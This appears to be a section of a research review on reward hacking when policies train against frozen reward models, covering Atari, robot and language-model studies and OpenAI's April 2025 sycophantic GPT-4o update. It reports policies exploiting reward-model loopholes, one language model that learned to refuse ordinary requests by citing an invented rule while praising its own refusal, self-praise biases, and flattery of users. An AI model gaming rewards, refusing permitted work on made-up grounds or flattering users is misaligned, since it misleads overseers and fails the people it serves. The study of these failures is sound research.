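In 2018, Ibarz and colleagues froze reward models from their Atari experiments and trained new agents on them from scratch for 50 million steps. For each of nine games, they used the reward model from the most successful run of joint training. These models came from the full schedule of 6,800 comparisons, which a program made using the game's score, so human error cannot explain the results.

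The new agents did not do significantly better than joint training in any game, although they seemed to have an advantage. A finished reward model can give useful guidance from the first step, whereas joint training starts with a model fitted to only 500 comparisons. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the new agents did much worse. The training curves for these three games, with one run for each, show the predicted reward rising sharply as the game score plummets.

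The researchers chose these three games because they are hard to explore. Without demonstrations from an expert player, joint training made no progress in Montezuma's Revenge or Private Eye. But poor exploration alone would have kept the predicted reward low as well as the true reward. The new agents instead found plenty of wrong behaviour that the reward model scored highly.

An arbitrary constant in the learned reward can't explain the failures either. The system hid the ends of lives and games from the agents, so play looked to them like one endless attempt, where such a constant is harmless. The reward models also fit reasonably well where the researchers checked them. In Montezuma's Revenge, the reward learned from the program's comparisons matched the true reward well on the behaviour of a successful agent. A reward model can therefore be accurate on one agent's behaviour and still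 contain loopholes that another agent finds.

Similar loopholes appeared during joint training, but they did not last. The score sometimes dropped for a while as the predicted reward rose, especially with noisy labels. Once an exploit was common enough to appear in the clips being compared, new labels lowered its reward. Ibarz and colleagues found persistent reward hacking only when they stopped the feedback.

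The frozen models would probably have been worse if humans had labelled the clips instead of a program. In separate runs of joint training with human labels, raters preferred clips in which the agent seemed to explore in a particular direction, and the agent got stuck in repetitive behaviour as a result of the rewards learned from those labels. Scores in Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong were clearly lower than with the program's labels.

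It is still unclear why freezing failed in these three games and not in the other six. The demonstrations may have confined most clips to a narrow route through the game, leaving the reward model with little data from elsewhere. This explanation would fit the later gridworld results of McKinney and colleagues, but the Atari experiment did not vary the clips. The new agents also received no corrective labels and had to repeat the clumsy early behaviour that the original agents had outgrown. Continuing to train the original agents on the frozen models would have shown whether the lack of new labels was enough to cause the failures.

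### Familiar tasks with unfamiliar images

Predicted Reward Fine-Tuning, which Wang and colleagues developed to adapt image-based policies, requires much less of the reward model because the task and the physics stay the same and only the appearance of the surroundings changes. The researchers trained a policy and a reward model together in a simulator that supplied the true reward. They then froze the reward model, changed the images, and continued training the policy on predicted rewards.

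The experiments used six simulated tasks with a video playing in the background, in an easy and a hard version. The table shows the average return and standard deviation over four runs with the hard version. The starting policy had already trained on altered images to make it more robust.

| Task | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Spinning an object with a finger | 151 ± 118 | 193 ± 115 |
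| Balancing a pole on a cart | 303 ± 64 | 860 ± 198 |
| Swinging the pole up | 376 ± 70 | 510 ± 289 |
| Walker, standing | 849 ± 64 | 904 ± 47 |
| Walker, walking | 377 ± 172 | 560 ± 114 |
| Walker, running | 171 ± 40 | 154 ± 45 |

Across both versions, the method had the best average in 10 of 12 cases when compared with four alternatives, including the policy without fine-tuning. Most gains with the easy backgrounds were small because the policies already did well there. For running with the hard background, the score dropped from 171 to 154. The researchers suspect that the reward model's errors were too large to give useful guidance, but the drop is well within the variation between runs, as is the gain in spinning.

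A second set of tests also changed the colours and the camera position, at strengths from 0.1 to 0.5. Fine-tuning raised the average return at every strength. The largest gain was at 0.4, where the return rose by about 50% after 10,000 steps and 70% after 50,000, by which point learning had levelled off. Gains were smaller at 0.1 and 0.2, where the policy needed little fine-tuning, and at 0.5, where the reward model was less accurate.

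The reward model's errors were mostly of a harmless kind. To measure them, Wang and colleagues showed it the same walker states with the original and the changed background. The predictions for the changed images were noisier and more conservative, but they roughly followed

r̂ = k · r + b

with k above zero, which leaves the ranking of policies intact if all attempts last equally long. The reward model had also learned from the whole training history of the original policy, from its first clumsy attempts to its skilled ones. A policy that faltered in the new surroundings would therefore mostly reach body positions that the reward model had seen before, against a different background. The learning algorithm helped as well, since it also rewards randomness in the policy's actions, which makes it tolerate some error in the reward.

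The researchers also moved a policy from a simulator to a real robot arm, which had to bring its gripper within 5 cm of a red disc on a table. Fine-tuning on predicted rewards raised the number of successes from 13 to 17 in 25 episodes (52% to 68%), a difference that chance could easily produce. The change in behaviour is better evidence that fine-tuning helped. The original policy sometimes failed by repeating the same movement to the edge of the table wherever the disc was, and the fine-tuned policy reached a target that it had previously been unable to reach. None of these experiments included a policy fine-tuned on the true reward in the new surroundings, so they do not show how much the reward model's errors reduced performance.

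### Freezing a reward model to close a loophole

A frozen reward model can also protect a policy when the rewards observed during training are faulty. In *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski study seven tasks in which the agent observes a reward with a loophole. In one task, a simulated four-legged robot called the Ant gets a large bonus for hitting the ground hard while running fast, as if a motion sensor had malfunctioned. The true reward excludes this bonus.

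Their main method keeps using the observed rewards but screens transitions before the agent can learn from them. If an observed reward differs noticeably from the reward model's prediction, the system makes two copies of the agent and trains both for the same number of steps, one with the new transition in its data and one without. It then runs both copies for n steps from the same starting states and scores each run with the current reward model and the current value estimate Q:

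score = r̂₀ + γr̂₁ + … + γⁿ⁻¹r̂ₙ₋₁ + γⁿQ(sₙ, aₙ)

The system keeps the transition only if the copy that learned from it scores at least as well on average as the other copy. Otherwise it discards the transition and restarts the attempt.

Both copies train for many steps because a single update barely changes the policy. In the grid worlds, each copy trains for 5,000 steps, which is enough for the agent to start using the loophole if the transition leads it there. Opryshko and colleagues prove that if the score is within ε of the true return for both copies, the system rejects every transition that would lower the true return by more than 2ε. The method performed about as well as training on the true reward in all seven tasks. On the three simulated robots, it took 1.8 to 4.2 times as long as ordinary training.

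To measure how much the screening contributed, the researchers removed it, froze the reward model after pretraining, and trained agents on its predictions alone. They compared these agents with others that had the same pretrained networks but learned from the true reward, with ten runs of each. On average, the agents trained on the frozen model's predictions did as well as those trained on the true reward in two of the four grid worlds and on all three simulated robots.

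The robot results are surprising because the reward models had learned only from random movements, which rarely include fast running. The true rewards depend mainly on simple quantities such as forward speed or distance to a target, so a network can probably extrapolate them. Random movements almost never triggered the bonuses, so the models had not learned to predict those. Pretrained policies did much worse without further training, which shows that the agents learned a good deal from the predicted rewards.

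Some individual runs failed in ways the averages don't show. In one Ant run, the agent exploited errors in the reward model, and its predicted return rose far above any achievable true return while its true performance collapsed. Three of the ten frozen-model runs for Ant ended below the worst of the ten true-reward runs, as did three of ten for HalfCheetah, the simulated two-legged runner. If freezing made no difference, we would expect about one in ten to end that low. The excess is only suggestive with so few runs, but an average over several runs is a poor guide to the risk in a single run.

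The clearest failure was in a grid world called Absent Supervisor, where the shortest path to the goal crosses a punishment cell. During pretraining, a supervisor was always present and the agent received a penalty for entering the cell. Afterwards the supervisor was missing half of the time, and the agent was still supposed to avoid the cell. Nine of the ten frozen-model runs ended below the worst true-reward run. The observed reward also stayed low, so the agents were following wrong predictions rather than collecting the reward available in the supervisor's absence.

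In a related experiment, raising the number of supervisors from one to ten changed only the agent's observation, yet the predicted rewards deviated significantly from the true ones. A purely visual change is therefore not always as harmless as it was for the simulated walker. The harm depends on whether the predictions still rank good behaviour above bad.

The frozen model also failed in Tomato Watering, where stepping into a bucket makes every tomato look watered. The observed return rose well above what real watering could achieve, while true performance fell. A reward model that receives only the agent's distorted view cannot distinguish tomatoes that only look watered from those that are, however much data it has. The screening method avoided this failure only because the researchers gave it a model of the world without the illusion, so this task was not a fair comparison of the two methods.

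### Robots that learn from scored videos

General-purpose reward models for robots judge videos of tasks that they have not trained on. In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) trained models to grade an attempt from 1 to 5, then used the larger model, which has 8 billion parameters, to train a real robot arm. The learning algorithm left the arm's pretrained diffusion policy unchanged and only chose the starting numbers, normally random, from which the policy generated movements. This technique is known as diffusion steering. Training lasted 6,000 steps for each of two new tasks, and the table gives success rates over 20 trials.

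| Source of the reward | Toy onto towel | Opening a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 5% | 10% |
| A person's judgement | 75% | 90% |
| RoboReward | 50% | 80% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |

Rewards from RoboReward produced most of the improvement that human judgement did, without anyone labelling attempts. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, Google's general robotics model, was much less useful, although its grades were only moderately less accurate, with an average error of 0.91 grades on a test set of robot videos, compared with 0.67 for RoboReward.

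Lee and colleagues also compared types of reward in three simulated tasks. Policies trained on a learned progress score did nearly as well as policies trained on the true reward, whether the score was continuous or had five grades. Policies trained on a model that had learned only to distinguish success from failure did significantly worse. They conclude that a useful progress reward is easier to learn than a useful success-or-failure reward.

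In the same simulations, a reward model's accuracy on held-out attempts correlated at 0.83 with the performance of the trained policy. This is encouraging for offline tests, but most of the reward models compared were snapshots of one model at different stages of training, so they differed mainly in how much they had learned. The wrong-drawer experiments of Luo and colleagues showed that it is harder to choose between two well-trained models that fail in different situations.

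The comparison in *Robometer* was less favourable to RoboReward. It used the smaller, 4-billion-parameter version of RoboReward, and the reward model's output also determined when an attempt had succeeded and should end. The robot had to lift a bowl out of a dish rack and put it on a cluttered table. The starting policy succeeded in 4 of 20 trials (20%). After 10,000 steps of diffusion steering, which took about 40 minutes of robot time, the success rate was 55% with RoboReward and 85% with Robometer.

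| Reward model | Correctly detected successes | False successes |
|---|---|---|
| RoboReward | 6 | 45 |
| Robometer | 18 | 0 |

During training, about seven of every eight successes that RoboReward signalled were false, often because the robot had picked up the wrong object. Each false success also ended the attempt, which spared the policy further penalties, since every step before success earned −1 plus a predicted progress between 0 and 1. If the predicted progress is always 0.5, then with a discount factor of 0.995, an attempt that runs to the limit of 240 steps has a return of about −70, while one that ends at step 60 has a return of about −26. A false success at step 60 therefore raises the return by about 44, even before counting any reward for the success itself.

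The policy trained on RoboReward still improved, so frequent false successes do not prevent all learning. They did more harm in a longer task, where the robot had to put a toy corn cob in a pot and then cover the pot with a lid. RoboReward often gave the maximum score when the corn landed near the pot, and the system then moved on to the lid. The success rate stayed at 20%, and the trained policy often dropped the corn into other parts of the dish rack. With Robometer's rewards, the success rate rose to 70%.

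Robometer had no false successes on the bowl task, but in the drawer experiments of Luo and colleagues it too gave high scores to failures involving the wrong object.

Zhang and colleagues tested their reward model, ReWiND, on eight simulated tasks for which it had seen no demonstrations. After 100,000 steps, policies trained with ReWiND had an average success rate of 79%, excluding the highest and lowest quarters of the results, compared with about 40% for the best competing reward model. The ReWiND policies also received a bonus for each true success, but policies trained only on that bonus almost never succeeded, so it cannot explain the result alone. The predicted rewards were also used in pretraining, so the simulated comparison does not isolate their effect during online learning.

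On a real two-armed robot, about an hour of online training raised average success on five tasks from 12% to 68%, while training with the competing reward model raised it from 8% to 10%. The starting policy made a large difference. Training did not help a policy that confidently did the wrong task, partly because the algorithm kept the policy close to its starting point and partly because unlearning bad behaviour takes a long time.

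### Learning from random actions

A reward model faces a much harder test when the policy starts with random actions, because almost all of the policy's early attempts fail. In *SOLE-R1*, Schroeder, Weng and colleagues (2026) ran this test on 40 tasks in four simulators and on a real robot. The policies had no demonstrations, true rewards or success signals. The reward model, also called SOLE-R1, compares video frames, writes out its reasoning about what has changed, and estimates progress at each time step.

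Policies trained on rewards from SOLE-R1 succeeded at least half the time on 24 tasks, compared with 7 tasks for GPT-5's rewards and 5 for Gemini's. Policies trained on rewards from Robometer, RoboReward and ReWiND almost never succeeded outside one simulator, where their success rates exceeded 40% on four tasks.

Schroeder and colleagues distinguished two kinds of failure by comparing the highest progress the reward model predicted with the highest true reward the policy achieved. If predicted progress is high and true reward is low, the policy has exploited the reward model. If both are low, the reward model has correctly given the failure a low score but has given the policy too little guidance to improve. GPT-5 and Gemini failed mostly in the first way, and SOLE-R1 mostly in the second. The second kind is safer because a developer who watches only the predicted reward can see that training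 has not worked.

Changes to SOLE-R1's training data help explain the difference. The full dataset includes many imperfect attempts, which the researchers made by adding random movements to simulated demonstrations and reversing parts of real videos. When they trained a version on expert attempts with only simple reversals, exploitation increased substantially because states that merely looked close to the goal received inflated scores. Removing the written reasoning instead made the predicted progress flatter and noisier, and more policies failed for lack of guidance.

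Experiments in *Robometer* support the same conclusion. The researchers trained versions of the reward model on simulated data and used each to train policies from scratch to close a drawer and a microwave oven. The version also trained on failed attempts ranked new attempts most accurately and trained policies fastest. These policies learned two to four times as quickly as policies rewarded only for completing the task.

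Training on the same two tasks can fail badly with another reward model. *Dream2Reward* (2026) compares the Dream2Reward model with Robo-Dopamine, an earlier robot reward model, using the same learning algorithm and five runs. In the microwave task, many of the policies trained on Robo-Dopamine gained predicted reward without getting closer to closing the door. Among the fifth of saved policies with the highest predicted reward, the true success rate was 0.5% with Robo-Dopamine and 100% with Dream2Reward. Predicted reward was therefore a reliable way to choose the final policy with Dream2Reward but not with Robo-Dopamine.

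Dream2Reward learns only from successful demonstrations, so exploitation can be prevented without examples of failure. However, it has shown this on only two simulated tasks, compared with 40 for SOLE-R1.

Newer models are more accurate than most of those in these experiments. According to *FLORA*, the average error on the RoboReward test set is 0.40 grades for its own reward model and 0.55 for GPT-6 Astra. Finding the exact moment of a failure is still difficult. *FLORA*'s model identified 53% of the time steps that people had labelled as failures but also flagged about 11% of normal steps, while GPT-6 Astra identified none of the failures. A model that locates failures poorly may judge finished attempts well but still give poor step-by-step rewards.

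### Which explanations the studies can separate

The studies differ in nearly every respect that could explain their results.

| Study | Reward model's training data | Starting policy | Steps on predicted rewards | What was new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ibarz and colleagues | Clips from another agent's training | From scratch | 50 million | The agent's behaviour |
| Wang and colleagues | The policy's whole training history | Skilled with the original images | About 50,000 | Images |
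| Opryshko and colleagues | Versions without the loophole, or random movements | Pretrained on the same data | 10,000 to 1 million | Behaviour, and parts of some grid worlds |
| Lee and colleagues | Graded videos of many robots | 5–10% success | 6,000 | Task |
| *Robometer* | Successes and failures of many robots | 20% success | 10,000 | Scene and objects |
| Zhang and colleagues | Demonstrations, some partly rewound | Pretrained on related tasks | 50,000 to 100,000 | Task |

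Comparisons within a study are the most reliable. In Absent Supervisor, the frozen-model and true-reward agents differed only in their rewards, so errors in the reward must have caused the collapse. Lee and colleagues' human-reward control serves the same purpose on a robot. In the bowl task, the two reward models supplied both the rewards and the signal to end an attempt, so that experiment cannot show whether errors in the rewards or in the signal did more harm.

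Long training could explain the Atari failures, since those runs lasted a thousand times as long as the fine-tuning on changed images. Nobody knows whether the gains from that fine-tuning would last for 50 million steps. But training length alone does not determine the outcome, since the agents in Absent Supervisor collapsed within 10,000 steps, while most of the simulated robots remained stable for up to a million.

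SOLE-R1 and Dream2Reward both trained successful policies from scratch, while the policies that learned to open the wrong drawer started with some skill, so starting from scratch does not determine the outcome either. Initial skill probably still helps by making real successes common enough for the policy to learn from them. That could explain why Robometer worked well with a pretrained robot policy but led to almost no success in most simulators when the policy started with random actions. The two experiments also used different tasks, robots and algorithms, so the comparison is only suggestive.

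Several of the robot studies also limited what the policy could do. Diffusion steering selects among movements that the pretrained network can already generate, whereas an Atari agent can learn any sequence of button presses. This limit may rule out some strange exploits, but in experiments by Luo and colleagues, similarly restricted policies still learned to open the wrong drawer.

Coverage has the most direct support, because researchers have varied the reward model's data while leaving the policy's training unchanged. Adding imperfect attempts reduced exploitation in *SOLE-R1*, and adding failed ones sped up learning in *Robometer*. These additions changed both the amount and the kind of data, so the experiments don't show which failures should be included in the reward model's training data. Better coverage also cannot solve a problem like the bucket in Tomato Watering, where the input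 lacks the necessary information.

None of these studies trained policies from several starting points on the same frozen reward model while recording true reward throughout a long run. Such an experiment would show whether a skilled start prevents exploitation or only delays it. Labelling the states in which predicted and true reward diverged would also let researchers check whether those states were missing from the reward model's data.

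## Results with language models

Researchers can count how often a robot opens the right drawer, but few requests to a chatbot have such a clear test of success, and paying people to judge responses at every stage of training would cost too much. Many experiments with language models therefore treat a larger model's judgement, rather than people's, as the true reward. This makes long runs easy to measure, but people might not agree with the larger model.

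### One prompt, one response, one score

Training follows the loop described earlier, with the frozen reward model giving one score to each whole response. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard version, in which a KL penalty keeps the policy close to the reference policy.

Several of the studies below use Group Relative Policy Optimisation (GRPO), a policy-gradient algorithm that samples a group of responses to the same prompt, often eight, and compares each score with the rest of the group:

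advantage = (score − group mean) / group standard deviation

Responses with a positive advantage become more likely. The learned reward's arbitrary zero point and its scale both cancel out. Cancelling the scale is a drawback when the scores are close together. If eight responses score between 8.90 and 8.95 out of 9, the division makes those differences count as much as a spread from 1 to 9. Training then continues at full strength on differences that may be entirely error.

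Many of these runs also had no KL penalty, so little except the number of steps limited how far the policy moved.

### A curve with a peak

Most later measurements build on *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). In it, Gao, Schulman and Hilton used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the gold standard to label 100,000 pairs of responses. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of those labels. They then froze each small model and optimised a language model against it, either by picking the best of n responses or by reinforcement learning with PPO. The gold reward is the gold model's score, shifted so that the initial policy gets zero.

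Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the initial one. Gold reward followed these formulas:

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The coefficient α sets how steeply gold reward rises at first, and β sets how soon losses offset the gains. These losses occur mostly because the policy leaves the region where the reward model is accurate. The predicted reward keeps growing, roughly in proportion to d. Both formulas are empirical fits without a theoretical derivation, and the one for reinforcement learning cannot hold near d = 0, where its slope is infinite. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the gold reward well up to n = 60,000.

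For reinforcement learning, the gold reward peaks at log d = α/β − 1, where it equals βd. With the illustrative values α = 1 and β = 0.4, the peak is at d = e^1.5, or about 4.5.

| d | KL divergence | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 4 | 1.45 |
| 3 | 9 | 1.68 |
| 4.5 | 20 | 1.79 |
| 6 | 36 | 1.70 |
| 8 | 64 | 1.35 |
| 10 | 100 | 0.79 |
| 12.2 | 148 | 0.00 |

The policy achieves more than half of the possible gain by a KL divergence of 1. Gold reward stays within 7% of its peak from 9 to 36, so on this curve a developer would not need to stop at exactly the right moment. By 148, the policy is no better than when it started.

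Larger reward models had a smaller β, while α hardly changed under reinforcement learning. Small changes in β affect the peak greatly because β appears in an exponent in the formula for the peak. Lowering it from 0.4 to 0.35 in the example raises the peak by a quarter, to 2.24, and doubles the KL divergence at which the peak occurs, to 41.

Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than guessing, whatever their size. Above that, more comparisons raised the gold reward and reduced over-optimisation, though the coefficients changed less smoothly than they did with model size. Using four times as much data helped substantially, but going through the same data four times instead of once made no difference. There was also weak evidence that reward models with equal loss on held-out comparisons were equally robust to optimisation, whether the low loss came from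 model size or from more data.

A policy five times as large gained less gold reward, since it started from a higher level, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence. With only two policy sizes, this is weak evidence for predictions about much stronger policies. KL divergence is also a poor way to compare methods, because reinforcement learning needed far more of it than best-of-n for the same gain. A safe limit for one method is therefore little help in setting a limit for the other.

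### How far more comparisons help

The same curve appears in methods without a separate reward model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy on pairs of preferred and rejected responses without scoring them first. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, used GPT-4's preferences in place of gold reward and found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits these methods. The formula's typical error was half that of a quadratic curve in KL divergence.

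Gao and colleagues had no formula for how the peak depends on the number of comparisons, M. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive one from a simple model. In it, the true rewards of all possible responses are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and a fraction p of the responses is relevant to any given prompt. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM are relevant. However well a reward model uses the labels, it cannot do better than find the best of those, and the best of m normal draws is on average at most σ√(2 log m) above the mean. A KL divergence of K allows a gain of at most σ√(2K). Together, and with a small correction for prompts that have no relevant response in the data, these limits give

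gain ≤ σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

The upper limit on the gain rises very slowly with data. With p = 1, it is 3.9σ for a thousand comparisons and 5.4σ for a million. The formula also suggests how far to train, with each doubling of the number of comparisons adding only about 0.69 to the KL divergence worth using. It does not describe the decline in true reward after the peak. In the construction that Aouad and colleagues use to show that the limit is nearly attainable, predicted and true reward agree on average, so true reward does not decline.

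In the experiments, a 70-billion-parameter gold model supplied between 600 and 300,000 comparisons to reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. For the smallest reward model, a straight line in √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons, explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold reward, compared with 80% for √M and 57% for M. A line in log M explained 99.0%, too close to √(log M) to tell which is right, although √(log M) fit better for the two larger models. The results are therefore good evidence that additional comparisons bring diminishing returns, but weaker evidence for the exact formula.

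Each increase in data also added new prompts, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of more comparisons from the effect of more varied ones. The researchers also only selected or reweighted responses the initial policy had written. Training can produce responses unlike any of those, and the law remains untested on such responses.

### Reward models that reason before they score

Many newer reward models are language models that act as judges, either giving a verdict directly or writing out their reasoning first. Two studies from 2026 compared these two types and got opposite results.

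In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used gpt-oss-120b, an open model that reasons before it answers, as the gold judge. It scored responses from 0 to 9, and the researchers trained small judges to reproduce its scores. The reasoning judges among them also learned from the gold judge's written reasoning. The researchers then trained three language models on the frozen judges' scores for up to 1,200 steps.

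Every policy trained on a direct judge over-optimised, and most reached the maximum predicted reward of 9 while their gold reward fell. With larger judges, the gold reward peaked higher and fell later, in line with the results of Gao and colleagues. With reasoning judges, the gold reward kept rising. Tests on held-out responses would not have predicted this difference. A direct judge with 14 billion parameters agreed with the gold judge slightly better than a reasoning judge with 4 billion did (87.8 against 85.9, where 100 is perfect), but only the reasoning judge led to a high gold reward. Giving the large direct judge scoring guidelines written by the gold judge raised its agreement to 89.7, but policies still exploited it.

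The high gold rewards also came from exploitation. One of the three policies, trained from Llama 3.1, learned to refuse ordinary requests, cite an invented rule as the reason, and add text praising its own refusal. The researchers read more than 100 responses and found this pattern consistently. The gold judge still scored such responses highly after the researchers rewrote its instructions to warn against the trick. GPT-4.1, the judge in a public benchmark, preferred the policy's creative writing to a baseline model's about 90% of the time.

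In an experiment with a gold model, responses are judged good if the gold model scores them highly. If the frozen reward model and the gold model share a weakness, a policy that exploits it will raise both scores and appear to improve. Gao and colleagues cautioned that their formulas might fail once policies could actively manipulate a reward model, though they considered their own policies too weak to do so. In experiments by Liu and colleagues, a policy with 8 billion parameters was capable of this manipulation.

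Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, found an advantage for direct judges over reasoning judges in creative writing. During training, a small frozen judge compared two new stories from the policy, and an online version of DPO made the policy favour the winner. A gold judge, trained on votes on Reddit stories to pick the better of two without reasoning, rated the policies. Reasoning judges were more accurate on held-out pairs of stories at every size, but direct judges led to a higher peak gold rating in seven of eight settings. Policies trained with direct judges also lost less after the peak, an average of 60 rating points compared with 130. One reasoning judge produced a better policy at 79% accuracy than it did after further training had raised its accuracy to 82%.

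These results conflict less than they appear to. Liu and colleagues also trained some reasoning judges without access to the gold judge's reasoning, and policies exploited those judges in the usual way. Raychev and colleagues' reasoning judges had no gold reasoning to learn from either, because their gold judge produced none. In both studies, the type of judge that worked most like the gold judge was more successful. Such a judge may share more of the gold judge's flaws, so that exploiting them raises both scores. Neither study tested this explanation, and Raychev and colleagues also trained their two types of judge by different methods.

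The paper's other checks give little reason to trust the gold ratings as a measure of good writing. When a different judge compared stories from two of the settings, the policies trained on direct judges won 42 of 80 comparisons, which is close to chance. In one setting, 94% of the stories from the best policy trained on a direct judge had the same opening line.

The benefit of a larger reward model is better supported, since Gao and colleagues, Liu and colleagues and Raychev and colleagues all found it. In the creative-writing experiments, a policy with 4 billion parameters kept improving as the direct judge grew to 14 billion, so it can help to use a reward model larger than the policy it trains.

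### How soon a policy finds a bias

An ordinary reward model has many biases at once, which makes it hard to explain why a policy exploits one of them and not another. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, therefore plant a single known bias. A language model scores each response against a rubric, a written list of criteria, and a second judge looks for one irrelevant feature:

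training reward = rubric score + 0.5 · (1 if the feature is present, otherwise 0)

The rubric score alone served as the true reward. The planted features were particular words, a particular format, phrases of blessing, and praise of the response within the response. The experiments tested each feature on two datasets, one for instruction following and one for health questions, using GRPO to train a 4-billion-parameter policy.

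The policy exploited the bias in six of the eight settings. The researchers date the start of this exploitation to the first step at which two measures have both passed a threshold: the gap between training reward and rubric score, and the share of high-scoring responses with the feature.

| Dataset | Planted feature | Odds ratio | Onset (step) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Particular words | 1.09 | 116 |
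| Instructions | Format | 0.86 | 301 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |
| Health | Blessing phrases | 1.02 | 68 |
| Health | Particular words | 0.91 | 91 |
| Health | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |

The odds ratio measures how strongly the feature was associated with real success during the first 60 steps, before any exploitation. It is the odds of finding the feature in a successful response divided by the odds of finding it in an unsuccessful one, so a value above 1 means the feature was more common in successful responses. Within each dataset, exploitation began earlier when the odds ratio was higher. This is probably because training reinforces such a feature along with the good responses that contain it, which is the explanation Egashira and colleagues gave for the word "Certainly".

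The evidence is only suggestive, because each setting was run once at the main bonus size. One set of three settings would fall into this order by chance one time in six, and both sets would do so one time in 36. Repeating some of the runs with bonuses of 0.3 and 1.0 did not change the pattern. The exact onset is also uncertain in some cases. For the format bias, it is as late as step 443 under other reasonable thresholds.

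On both datasets, the policy eventually exploited the bias toward self-praise, but a run stopped at step 400 would have shown no sign of this. Longer runs might also have revealed exploitation in the two settings where none appeared, blessing phrases in the instruction data and format in the health data. The researchers suspect that these features were too rare for the policy to come across in the time available.

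Once a feature began to spread, how fast it spread depended on how easily the policy could produce it. When asked directly, the initial model produced the required format in 66% of attempts and each of the other features in at least 95%. The format bias took about 140 steps to go from 20% to 30% of responses, and a larger bonus did not speed it up. The other features became at least 40 percentage points more common within 100 steps.

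The planted biases also differed in how much they hurt performance. On a separate test of health questions, training without a planted bias raised the score from 42.8 to 47.4. With a bonus for particular words, the score still rose to 44.4, but with a bonus for self-praise it fell to 36.1. Some of these losses barely showed up on a general benchmark in which a language model compares responses, perhaps because that model also favored what the policies had learned to do.

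### Rewards that depend on length

Response length is among the easiest features for a policy to change, and a fixed reward can make responses longer or shorter. PPO normally trains a second network, the critic, alongside the policy. The critic estimates how likely a partly written response is to succeed. Developers usually discard it after training, but in *Unlocking the Critic*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) froze a trained critic and used it as the reward for further training in mathematics.

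The critic was trained on 563,200 solutions marked by an automatic checker. On new solutions, it scored a random correct one above a random wrong one about 96% of the time, and 84% of the time when both were attempts at the same problem. It was also biased against long solutions. These are wrong more often, so they should score somewhat lower on average, but longer solutions scored lower even among attempts at the same problem with the same outcome (a correlation of −0.43). A policy trained on the raw score shortened its solutions by 73% within 100 steps and, in the researchers' words, "simply stops reasoning".

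Li and colleagues then estimated the effect of length from 512 checked solutions and subtracted it from the score. In the best run, accuracy on AIME 2026, a mathematics competition, reached 29.2%, above the 25.0% peak of a policy trained with the real checker, but the gain then disappeared. The policy still exploited whatever bias remained, so solutions drifted longer or shorter depending on how strongly the researchers had corrected for length.

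Training became stable once the researchers also replaced the corrected score with 1 if it was above a threshold and 0 otherwise. A policy gains nothing by raising a score further above the threshold, so a small remaining bias matters much less. In three runs of 310 to 378 steps, the average length stayed within 13% of its starting value. In the run they evaluated separately, accuracy over four tests was 41.1% after 300 steps, compared with 41.8% for a policy trained with the checker.

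However, both policies started at 40.0%, and training with the real checker added only 1.8 points, so the comparison was unlikely to reveal a weakness in the frozen critic. The policy trained on the critic also showed signs of slowly exploiting it. At the start, the share of solutions the critic approved was at most 1 percentage point higher than the share that were correct. By step 300 the gap was about 5 points, so a much longer run might have ended differently.

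The critic failed on solutions unlike those it was trained on. Under a limit of 1,024 tokens, fewer than 1% of solutions finished, and only 21% of the solutions that scored above the threshold were correct. When a policy was trained on the raw score under this limit, its accuracy on the validation problems fell from 49% to 39%.

*Better Call Reward* (Sahoo and Shenk, 2026) trained a language model with 8 billion parameters on yes-or-no legal questions, using a fixed formula as the reward. The formula standardises citations, legal terms and length, then adds them with weights of 1, 0.7 and 0.3, so it favours longer text. Although the formula is not learned, it never changes, so it acts like a frozen reward model that has learned only what legal writing looks like.

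Predicted reward rose from −0.5 to +1.7 during training, while the true reward, which is +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for none, stayed near zero. Accuracy fell from 50% to 7% because the share of responses containing an answer fell from 90% to 11%. The true reward barely reflected this drop, because a policy that rarely answers scores close to zero, as does one that guesses. Before training, 50% of responses were right and 40% wrong, for a true reward of 0.10. Afterwards, 7.2% were right and 3.7% wrong, for a true reward of 0.035.

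Sahoo and Shenk accept that some or all of the collapse could be due to answers being cut off. Responses could have at most 256 tokens, the instructions asked for the answer at the end, and the average response grew from 136 tokens to about 250. The formula kept rewarding length beyond the limit, so many answers were probably cut off. Sahoo and Shenk describe the policy as having learned not to commit itself, but establishing that would require testing it with a higher token limit, and they had only one training run.

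### The ChatGPT update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. Three days later, it began to withdraw the update because the model had become sycophantic. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

The update added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI noted that such feedback can favour agreeable responses. It believed that this and several other changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Before the release, standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour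 was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update. None of the tests it used to decide on the release specifically measured sycophancy.

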